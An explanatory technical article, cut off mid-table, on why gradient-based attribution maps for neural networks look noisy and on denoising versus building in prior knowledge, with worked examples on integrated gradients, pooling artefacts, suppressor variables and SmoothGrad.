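# Denoising attribution maps or building in prior knowledge: two ways to make neural network explanations readable

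## Attribution maps and the two ways of making them readable

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it contributed to a machine learning model's output. If the model labels photographs, the features are pixels, and the scores can be shown as a second image in which the pixels that mattered more are brighter. People use these maps to check what a model based its answer on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, gives the example of a radiologist who would likely trust a cancer diagnosis after learning that the model based it on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous.

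The models being explained are usually neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of simple functions with adjustable weights. Their simplest attribution maps tend to look like television static. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is denoising, which cleans up the map without changing the trained network. The other is building in prior knowledge, which people have before they compute any explanation, such as that neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object. That knowledge can go into the explanation method or the network itself.

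### The plain gradient map and integrated gradients

The model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns one number. A classifier computes a score for each class it can assign to an input, and f is the score for one class, such as "gazelle". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

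The plain gradient map gives feature i the score

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

which is the derivative of the output with respect to that feature, taken at the input one wants to explain. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it by analogy with a linear model. In f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the size of each weight shows how strongly its feature moves the output. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. To get a single value per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour channels. The resulting maps carry real information about location. The same researchers used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013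 contest and reached 46.4% error with a network trained on image labels alone, against 29.9% for the winner, which had more supervision.

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it misses a feature whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output.

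Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. It follows the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

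The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Both derivatives at the input are 1, so the plain gradient map is (1, 1). Integrated gradients averages the derivatives over the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Both derivatives are 0 while α is below one half, because 2α − 1 is negative and the function is flat, and both are 1 above one half. Each average is therefore 0.5. Multiplying it by the feature's change of 1 gives scores of (0.5, 0.5), which sum to 1, the change in output.

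A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points in this example, three fall in the sloping half, and each feature scores 0.6 instead of 0.5. With 25 points, each scores 0.52. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of the change in output, and they advise checking that the two match closely.

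The baseline matters more than the step count. If the baseline is moved to (1, 0), where the output is also 0, the scores at (1, 1) become (0, 1), because x₁ no longer changes along the path and the whole score is assigned to x₂. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, but any pixel that is black in the photograph then scores zero, however much the network depends on it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common choices, including the average input and a blurred copy of the image, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the first claims that integrated gradients is the unique method of its kind, and they supply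 new sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely.

### What people mean by noise

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call a map visually noisy when the pixels it highlights look randomly chosen to a human. In their example, a map for a photograph of a gazelle, the bright specks match the animal only roughly. The term describes how the map looks and leaves open whether the specks are errors. The scattered pixels may really be central to how the network reaches its decision, or the derivative may be a poor measure of importance, and Smilkov and colleagues say that one cannot tell in advance.

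How readable a map looks depends partly on the colour scale. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if they set the top of the scale, almost everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. Multiplying the map by the photograph also makes it look sharper, but an edge in the result may come from the photograph alone.

Signal processing offers a more exact vocabulary. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves of brightness, and the spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes over a given distance. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and sharp outlines need high ones. For example, the rows of scores 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 both give a score of 1 to half the pixels. Noisy maps resemble the second row, which, apart from its average, consists entirely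 of the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this on 1,000 images by computing the strength of each frequency in the maps, averaged over all directions. Maps built from gradients had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that only alter the input and record the change in output. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, condense the spectrum into one number, the expected frequency:

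EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is the frequency and S(ω) is the power of the map at that frequency, so a smoother map has a lower EF. Neither measure distinguishes spurious specks from the true outlines of objects, since specks and outlines are both high-frequency content.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "frequency". Spatial frequency concerns position in the image. The frequency content of the network, as a function of its pixel values, describes how abruptly the output changes when the brightness of the input changes. Connecting the two requires an argument about why gradients look the way they do.

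### Three places to intervene

Denoising changes how an attribution map is computed or displayed but leaves the network's weights unchanged. It aims to remove variation that someone has judged irrelevant. One method caps outliers. Another, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of the input.

Another approach also keeps the network fixed but changes what the explanation method assumes. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) treats finding an explanation as an optimization problem and adds a term for the user's knowledge to the cost function. The paper develops this method for counterfactual explanations, which show a change to the input that would alter the prediction. An explanation counts as compatible with the user's knowledge when the two rely on similar features.

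One can also change the network and its training so that even its plain gradient map is readable. For instance, an attribution penalty raises the training loss when the maps lack a desired property. In *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between knowledge put into the explanation method and knowledge put into the learning pipeline. They divide the pipeline into the training data, the architecture, the learning algorithm and the checking of the final model. Changing the method's assumptions and changing the network both count as using prior knowledge.

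Denoising and building in prior knowledge overlap. Someone who believes that neighbouring pixels should have similar scores can blur the finished map, search for an explanation while penalizing differences between neighbours, or train the network with a penalty on such differences, an option Smilkov and colleagues raise in the paper that introduces SmoothGrad. All three methods rely on the same belief, though blurring leaves it unstated. Integrated gradients also fits partly in both categories, because choosing a baseline means deciding what the absence of a signal looks like. The methods do differ sharply in which network they explain. Blurring and constrained search leave the original network unchanged, whereas retraining produces a different one, possibly with different errors. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, in *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, call this the dilemma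 between post-hoc and ante-hoc simplification.

### The trained model and the process behind the data

Prior knowledge is nearly always knowledge about the world, for example that tumours form connected patches or that certain genes act together. An attribution map describes a trained model, which does not necessarily follow the same patterns.

Haufe and colleagues show this with a two-feature example. Let Y be the quantity to predict, let X₂ be unrelated to Y, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y perfectly because X₂ cancels the disturbance in X₁. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 5, then X₁ is −4, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives X₁ a score of −4 and X₂ a score of 5. X₂ gets the larger score even though it is unrelated to Y. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. In medicine, age could be one. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not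 on age, but a good model will still use age to correct for the age-dependent baseline of blood pressure. An analyst who removed X₂ from the map because it is unrelated to Y would hide the fact that the model relies on it.

Whether a map should describe the model or the data depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value, a score from game theory that averages a feature's added contribution over all the orders in which features could become known. The interventional version ignores correlations with the known features when filling in the unknown ones, while the observational version takes them into account. In a mortality model that did not include body mass index, the observational version gave that index some importance because it correlates with features the model did use.

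An observational ranking can credit features that the model ignores but that correlate with ones it uses. This would mislead a rejected loan applicant, since changing those features wouldn't change the model's decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model on real loan data, ranked each applicant's features, and set up to ten of the top ones to their average values. Predicted default risk fell far more when they used the interventional ranking. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. In this test, the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the interventional ranking reproduced that arbitrary choice. Training with a different penalty, the Elastic Net, spread the weight over correlated genes within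 the model itself. Knowledge of the correlations between genes could therefore be built into either the explanation or the training.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) calls the two purposes model audit and scientific inference. Both are common. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 58.8% had wanted to understand patterns in data and 52.9% had wanted to debug a model (respondents could give more than one answer).

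In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon remains however accurate the model becomes. Testing accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and testing an explanation compares it with the model. Neither test examines the structure of the phenomenon, so a model that has found the mechanism and one that merely predicts its results can pass equally well. A map can still suggest a hypothesis, provided that theory or an experiment outside the model supports it. The argument seems right, and it gives prior knowledge a legitimate role in scientific work that it does not automatically have in an audit.

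### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They warn against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the model's reasons.

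Practitioners often conflate plausibility and faithfulness. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents had evaluated explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

Recent experiments confirm that plausibility can rise without much change in the model's behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading shortcuts, such as a coloured square that appeared with a particular class. Training that pushed the maps towards the clothing improved one measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped rose by at most 1.6 points, and more plausible maps were not reliably more faithful.

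Faithfulness has no single agreed measure. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when one removes the features an explanation ranks highest, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when one keeps only those features, and a small fall is good. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which such criteria rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A small extension of the earlier example produces such a case. Let f = 0.6 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.4 × x₃, with all three features equal to 1 and removal meaning 0. The first explanation ranks x₁ highest, and the second ranks x₃ highest. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.6 and removing x₃ lowers it by 0.4, so the first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 1 and keeping only x₃ lowers it by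 0.6, so the second scores better on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because x₁ is necessary for the larger part of the output but contributes nothing without x₂.

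## Finding out where the noise comes from

Noise in an attribution map can have several causes, which call for different treatments. Some noise comes from the way the network shrinks an image while processing it. It can also come from abrupt changes in the function the network computes, from the random numbers that training started with, or from features the model uses to cancel a disturbance. The maps may look much the same whatever the cause, so telling the causes apart takes experiments.

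### Pooling and striding

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the image and outputs a weighted sum at each position. These networks also downsample the image, or reduce its resolution, several times. Max-pooling does this by keeping only the largest value in each small block. A strided convolution does it by moving the kernel two or more pixels at a time.

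Both operations affect the gradient. Suppose a max-pooling layer receives a block of four pixels with the values 3, 1, 2 and 0, and outputs 3. A tiny change to any of the last three pixels would not alter the output, so the backward pass gives the whole gradient to the first pixel and zero to the others. Average pooling would give each pixel a quarter of the gradient. Over a whole image, max-pooling produces isolated specks in the gradient, while average pooling spreads it evenly.

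*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of striding on an image of 16 by 16 pixels that all have the value 1. The kernel has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row, and it moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The derivative of the summed output is therefore 1 at three pixels of every 2 by 2 block and −1 at the fourth, which produces a regular checkerboard from a uniform image. If the kernel moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its derivative would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

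Muzellec and colleagues looked for this effect in ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They followed the gradient backwards from the prediction to the input and measured its high-frequency content, or fine detail, at every layer, for instance by compressing it and checking the file size. The high-frequency content jumped at each downsampling step and changed little in between. They then replaced max-pooling and striding with average pooling. The two versions of the network had matching high-frequency content until the first change of resolution, after which the version with average pooling had less. In VGG16, an older 16-layer network, max-pooling that moved one pixel at a time added less high-frequency content than max-pooling that moved two. Moving four pixels at a time made little further difference.

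To test whether training caused the detail, Muzellec and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks with random weights. Trained and untrained ResNet50s had about the same high-frequency content, and the untrained VGG16 had slightly more than the trained one. Checkerboards also remained after they averaged the gradients of 128 images, which should remove detail specific to any one image. This is good evidence that downsampling produces much of the fine detail in convolutional networks. However, replacing the pooling changes the network's function as well as its gradient, so that experiment cannot show whether the original network's output depends on the detail.

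Vision transformers have no max-pooling. They cut the image into square patches and combine them through attention, which computes the weight of each patch from the image itself. In the transformer that Muzellec and colleagues tested, training did seem to add high frequencies, perhaps because of the patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, also trace grid-like patterns to patches and attention. They accept that these patterns are part of the model's overall behaviour, but the patterns barely change from one image to the next and so explain little about a single prediction. One can find them by shifting or rotating the photograph slightly, computing a new map and reversing the movement in that map. The patterns from the patch grid will no longer line up with the original map, whereas detail from the object will.

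Attention adds another complication. In a version with a single number, a transformer layer computes F(x) = a(x) · x, where the multiplier a(x) itself depends on the input. The derivative is

F′(x) = a(x) + a′(x) · x

The term a(x) is the multiplier that the layer applied. The other term measures how fast the multiplier changes, and Wróbel and colleagues show that this term can dominate the gradient even when the multiplier hardly varies. In the simplest convolutional networks, the multiplier stays constant under small changes to the input, so the other term is zero almost everywhere. Consistent with this, *LibraGrad* (2024) finds that several transformer components unbalance the gradient on its way back to the input, while the operations of classical convolutional networks do not.

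### The filtered-gradient test

If the fine detail were irrelevant, a gradient without it should predict the model's output about as well as the full gradient. For a small change ε to the input, the first-order approximation is

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the plain gradient map. Muzellec and colleagues replaced it with a filtered gradient that contained only the spatial frequencies below a cutoff, and compared the prediction with the network's real output. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and perturbed each one in random directions by various amounts. The networks were ResNet50, a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer.

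Even with the strongest filter, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. The researchers also tested gradients that should carry no information. In ConvNeXt and the transformer, a gradient of zeros or a shuffled gradient gave about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient, and smooth blobs at random positions gave at least twice its error. The low frequencies therefore contain information about how the output changes. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are mostly noise, and they based a denoising filter called FORGrad on that conclusion.

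The test does not fully support the conclusion, because its result depends on which perturbations one tries. For example, a gradient of (2, 0) over two neighbouring pixels is the sum of a smooth part, (1, 1), and an alternating part, (1, −1). If both pixels brighten by 0.1, the full gradient and the smooth part both predict that the output will rise by 0.2. If the left pixel brightens by 0.1 and the right one darkens by 0.1, the full gradient still predicts a rise of 0.2, but the smooth part predicts no change.

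Random directions seldom line up with any particular pattern. Let h be the part of the gradient that the filter removes, r the length of the perturbation and d the number of features. For directions drawn uniformly at random, removing h adds an average squared error of

r² ‖h‖² / d

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. A perturbation of the same length aimed along h would add r² ‖h‖², without the division by d. With the 150,528 features of a typical colour photograph, the aimed perturbation has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one (the square root of d).

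So the test shows that the removed detail matters little for typical small changes. Other changes to that detail, such as a faint checkerboard laid over the photograph, might still affect the output considerably. The test would be much more informative if it also included perturbations that contain only the removed frequencies.

### Sharp transitions in the learned function

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the opposite suspicion, that a speckled map may be an accurate picture of a function that changes abruptly. Taking a derivative magnifies abrupt changes. The wave sin(ωx) has the derivative ω cos(ωx), so its slope grows with its frequency ω. In the function

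f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01 sin(1000x)

the ripple is only 1% as high as the main wave, but its slope is ten times as steep. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, by Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, proves the general statement: the 2025 paper shows that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over perturbed inputs damps them.

A theorem by Mehrpanah and colleagues links these frequencies, which concern pixel values, to the spatial frequencies of the map. Informally, if a network's power spectrum fades slowly towards high frequencies, so does the spatial spectrum of its gradient map.

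The proof approximates the trained network by a weighted sum of similarities to the training images:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, αᵢ is a learned weight and k is a kernel, which measures similarity (it is not the kernel of a convolution). The shape of k depends on the network's activation function, the simple non-linear function that follows each layer. The usual choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a sharp bend at zero. Networks with ReLU have a kernel that resembles exp(−|u|), where u is the difference between two pixel values, with a pointed peak at u = 0.

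Along a row of pixels, u passes from negative to positive where the brightness curves of the image being explained and a training image cross. The slope of the pointed kernel is 0.90 at u = −0.1 and −0.90 at u = 0.1, so the score can flip from strongly positive to strongly negative between neighbouring pixels. The slope of a rounded kernel, exp(−u²), would go only from 0.20 to −0.20. Brightness in a photograph mostly varies gradually, so u is roughly proportional to position near the crossing. A sharp change with respect to pixel value therefore becomes a sharp change across the map.

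The proof relies on many simplifications. It considers only one training image, requires at least one crossing and treats the image as continuous. It also assumes that values vary gradually across both the image and the patterns the network has learned, which rules out sharp edges. Mehrpanah and colleagues say nobody has proved that training on images yields such patterns, and they warn that the result may fail for data tables, where neighbouring columns need not resemble each other. Their experiments are therefore more persuasive than the theorem alone.

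In those experiments they replaced ReLU with a smooth function called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of SoftPlus rises gradually. Increasing β makes that rise steeper and brings SoftPlus closer to ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in β, using ten random seeds per dataset. They used Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) at two resolutions.

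They replaced the scores with their ranks, so that a few huge values would not dominate, and then compared the maps by expected frequency. Of the two rows compared earlier, 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 has an expected frequency of 4 cycles per row and 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 has one of about 1.3, with the average removed and the total power set to 1. On all the datasets, expected frequency rose on average as the activation came closer to ReLU.

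Smoothness reduced accuracy, though it is hard to judge by how much. ReLU networks learn faster, so for a fair comparison the researchers stopped training once a network reached 80% validation accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 or 60% on Imagenette. When they let training on Imagenette continue for about 200 passes through the data, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy, and the link between β and high frequencies became less clear. Perhaps those networks could not learn useful fine detail, but some of the difference may also arise because researchers have better-tested ways of choosing starting weights for ReLU. The clearest results come from networks that were far from fully trained, since 60% is a modest accuracy for ten classes.

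Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also increased the high-frequency content markedly, while depth had little effect. The prediction about activations failed in a vision transformer, where the plain gradient map had a slightly higher expected frequency with GELU, a smooth activation, than with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239, on the paper's scale).

Mehrpanah and colleagues also ask how far denoising moves an explanation away from the model. A denoised map shows the gradient of a smoothed surrogate f̃ in place of the original f. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

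G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The plain gradient map has a gap of zero by definition. For most denoising methods, nobody has written down the surrogate, so the researchers approximate the gap with the absolute change in expected frequency. In a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The plain gradient map of a similar network with a smooth activation (β = 0.9) had an expected frequency of 0.202 and no gap. Changing the activation thus gave a smoother map than SmoothGrad did, and the map still described the network it came from, though that was not the original ReLU network.

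Comparing expected frequencies can miss large differences between maps. The rows 1 0 1 0 and 0 1 0 1 differ at every pixel but have the same expected frequency, so the estimated difference between them is zero. Although a large change in expected frequency proves that a method has altered the map, a small change doesn't prove that the map stayed the same.

### Random initialisation

A network starts training with random weights and usually sees the data in random order. Networks trained with different random choices can be equally accurate and still have quite different gradients. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on Imagenette. All of them reached between 87.4% and 89.1% validation accuracy. For each photograph, the researchers computed the average map μ over the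 30 networks and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's score. They then took the ratio of signal to noise:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

If a pixel scores 1, −1, 3 and 1 in four networks, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the ratio is 0.7. For the plain gradient maps, the average ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what they had in common. The maps differed in more than fine speckle. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area highlighted in one network's map had almost no overlap with the area highlighted in the average map. Woerl and colleagues chose such examples by hand to show how large the variation can be.

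They also varied the training to see where the differences came from. A different optimizer gave a ratio of 0.79, so their fast training schedule did not cause the differences. Giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so the remaining randomness, such as data order, also matters. In small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio rose with width and fell with depth, and adding ReLU or max-pooling lowered it sharply.

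Woerl and colleagues replaced ReLU with SoftPlus in VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, and found no qualitative improvement. A smoother activation can therefore reduce the speckle in one map without making that map repeatable across training runs.

Denoising removes some of this variation. For ResNet18 on Imagenette, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.68, so the noise still outweighed the signal. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, reached 2.36. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) also finds that smoothing makes the maps of separately trained networks more alike, even when their training images differ.

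Averaging the maps of many retrained networks works better, because the random deviations partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks improve it about 5.5 times, from 0.59 to roughly 3.2. Retraining that many networks takes a lot of computation, and averaging cannot remove a pattern that all 30 share because of their architecture.

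The average of 30 gradients is the gradient of the average output, so the averaged map explains an ensemble that averages the scores of all 30 networks. This suits a researcher who wants to learn about tumours or genes and uses the network only as a tool. It could mislead someone checking the single network that a hospital has installed, because that network may rely on different features from the other 29. In an audit, the differences between retrained networks are information about each of them.

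Very small datasets make the problem worse. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) reports a benchmark that uses gradients to select features from molecular measurements of corals under heat stress. On a scale where 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical choices, the selected features scored between 0.00 and 0.06 when only the random seed changed, and between 0.13 and 0.30 when only the training samples changed. The starting weights therefore influenced the ranking more than the data did.

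### Suppressor variables

Some apparent noise would remain in a perfectly trained network with no sharp transitions, because of suppressor variables such as age in the blood-pressure example. Let s be the quantity to predict and d a disturbance unrelated to s. The model receives two features:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The function f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1) at every input, so the plain gradient map gives the suppressor x₂ as large a score as x₁.

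SmoothGrad averages the gradient over randomly perturbed inputs, which leaves these scores unchanged because the gradient is (1, −1) at every perturbed input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that smoothing has no effect on the gradient of any linear model.

Blurring the finished map is worse because it can erase scores that show how the model makes its prediction. If x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels, their scores of 1 and −1 average to 0. These alternating scores look like noise, but the model needs both pixels. Without x₂, its output would be s + d, and if d has a standard deviation of 2, the average squared error would rise from 0 to 4.

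Photographs could contain many such pairs. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the target can act as a suppressor. For example, a network might correct for strong sunlight by subtracting the background's brightness from the object's, which would mix positive and negative scores across the map.

How high a suppressor scores depends on the noise in the data. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a more general case in which both features contain noise, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear model satisfy

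w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

With c = 0.9 and σ₁ three times σ₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues prove that many other methods, including integrated gradients, also give suppressors nonzero scores.

They find the same for tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy. Such a test can show that the model needs x₂, but not whether x₂ is a suppressor or carries information about the target. Distinguishing the two also requires checking whether each feature is associated with the target on its own. In the example, the covariance of x₂ and s is zero, and methods that correct maps for suppressors rely on such covariances. The check is not conclusive, because some features are informative only together. If x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 at random and the target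 is their product, neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it.

Haufe and colleagues argue that suppressors make it unclear what it means for a model to use a feature. If the disturbance d changes in the real world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output of x₁ − x₂ stays the same, but if someone edits x₂ alone, the output changes. The model's calculation depends on x₂ even though its output contains no information about d, and a single score per feature cannot convey both facts.

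### Artefact or behaviour

Muzellec and colleagues treat most high-frequency content as an artefact, while Mehrpanah and colleagues treat it as a sign of what the network relies on. These positions conflict less than they seem. The backward pass through max-pooling or a strided convolution computes the exact derivative, so the specks are not calculation errors. They can come from the architecture, appear before any training and have little effect on small random changes, and still reflect how this particular function responds to its pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues also trace sharpness to the architecture. The operations the two groups blame are related too. ReLU picks the larger of its input and zero, and max-pooling picks the largest of several inputs, so both put bends in the function.

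A strided convolution can produce a checkerboard even though it is linear and has no bends, just as the suppressor weights (1, −1) can look like speckle. A noisy map therefore doesn't prove that the function is abrupt. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that learned patterns vary gradually across the image. Averaging over perturbed inputs can roughly distinguish the two causes, because specks from sharp transitions should fade as the perturbations grow, while specks from linear operations should remain.

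The disagreement is about what it means for a network to "rely" on fine detail. A network may respond to detail that it doesn't need for good predictions, and an experiment by Herdt and colleagues suggests that this happens. They took trained networks and replaced every strided convolution except the first with a smoother way of shrinking the image, training only the new parts to imitate the old ones. The attribution maps, computed at hidden layers, became less noisy. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 76.15% to 76.05% for ResNet50 and from 73.29% to 73.12% for the smaller ResNet34, so the networks evidently did not need the checkerboard pattern.

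But the original networks may still have depended on it. Herdt and colleagues deleted pixels in the order an attribution method ranked them, and the class score fell more slowly in the altered networks. They think this is probably because striding makes the original network depend more on some pixels than on others. If so, a smoother map of the original would hide a real, if unnecessary, feature of its behaviour.

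They also tried smoothing only the gradient, by averaging it over one-pixel shifts at each downsampling layer. To find the function that would have this gradient, they made the matching change to the forward pass. ResNet50's accuracy fell to 73.00%, and ResNet34's fell from 73.29% to 53.25%, so ResNet34's cleaner gradient belonged to a much less accurate classifier than the one it was supposed to explain.

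Whether to discard the detail therefore depends on what the map is being used to study. If an untrained network also produces the checkerboard, someone studying the objects in the photographs has good reason to ignore it, but someone auditing the network should keep it at least until perturbations at the same frequencies have failed to change the output. The noise in one map can also have several causes, in which case no single test will find them all.

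| Cause | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling or striding | Checkerboard that appears even before training | Swap in average pooling; compare with an untrained copy |
| Patches and attention in a transformer | Grid that stays in place when the picture moves | Shift or rotate the input slightly, then realign the maps |
| Sharp transitions in the function | Specks that fade as one averages over perturbed inputs | Retrain with a smoother activation and compare expected frequency |
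| Random initialisation | Highlighted areas that change between training runs | Retrain with new seeds and compute the signal-to-noise ratio |
| Suppressor variable | Scores of opposite sign that survive averaging over perturbed inputs | Remove the feature and measure the error; check separately whether it is associated with the target |

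## Denoising by averaging over random perturbations

SmoothGrad, which dates from 2017, averages the gradient maps of many slightly altered copies of an image. If the specks in a gradient map come from abrupt changes in the network's function, they should differ between copies while the stable part of the map stays in place, so averaging should remove much of the speckle. Most later methods of this kind change what they perturb or how they combine the maps.

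### The SmoothGrad procedure

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input and adds independent random noise to every feature of each copy. It then computes a plain gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

The noise εₖ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. People usually state σ as a percentage of the input range, so 10% noise on brightness values from 0 to 255 means a σ of 25.5.

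Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a second version that looked identical to a human, and recorded the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel. The network classified every image correctly, but the derivative fluctuated strongly. They concluded that an average over nearby images would be more meaningful than the derivative at any one of them. When they inspected 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They had no ground truth to compare with, so this is evidence only about how the maps look.

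The same averaging works with other attribution methods. One can, for instance, compute integrated gradients for each noisy copy and average those maps.

### The function behind the averaged map

The averaged map is itself a gradient, though of a different function. The smoothed surrogate is the model's average output over all possible noise values:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

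∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

and SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. The equation also holds for ReLU networks, because random noise has no chance of landing exactly on a bend. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this expected map from the average of a finite sample. The finite average is an exact gradient as well, namely that of the average of the n shifted functions f(x + εₖ), with the noise values held fixed.

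A function of one variable shows what the smoothing does:

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x)

This function is a straight line plus a small, fast ripple. Its derivative is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which equals 6 at x = 0. Averaging a sine wave of frequency ω over Gaussian noise multiplies its height by exp(−σ²ω²/2) and changes nothing else. With σ = 0.05 and ω = 50, the factor is exp(−3.125), or about 0.044, so the gradient of the surrogate at x = 0 is about 1 + 5 × 0.044 = 1.22.

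| σ | Factor on the ripple | Gradient of the surrogate at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.00 |
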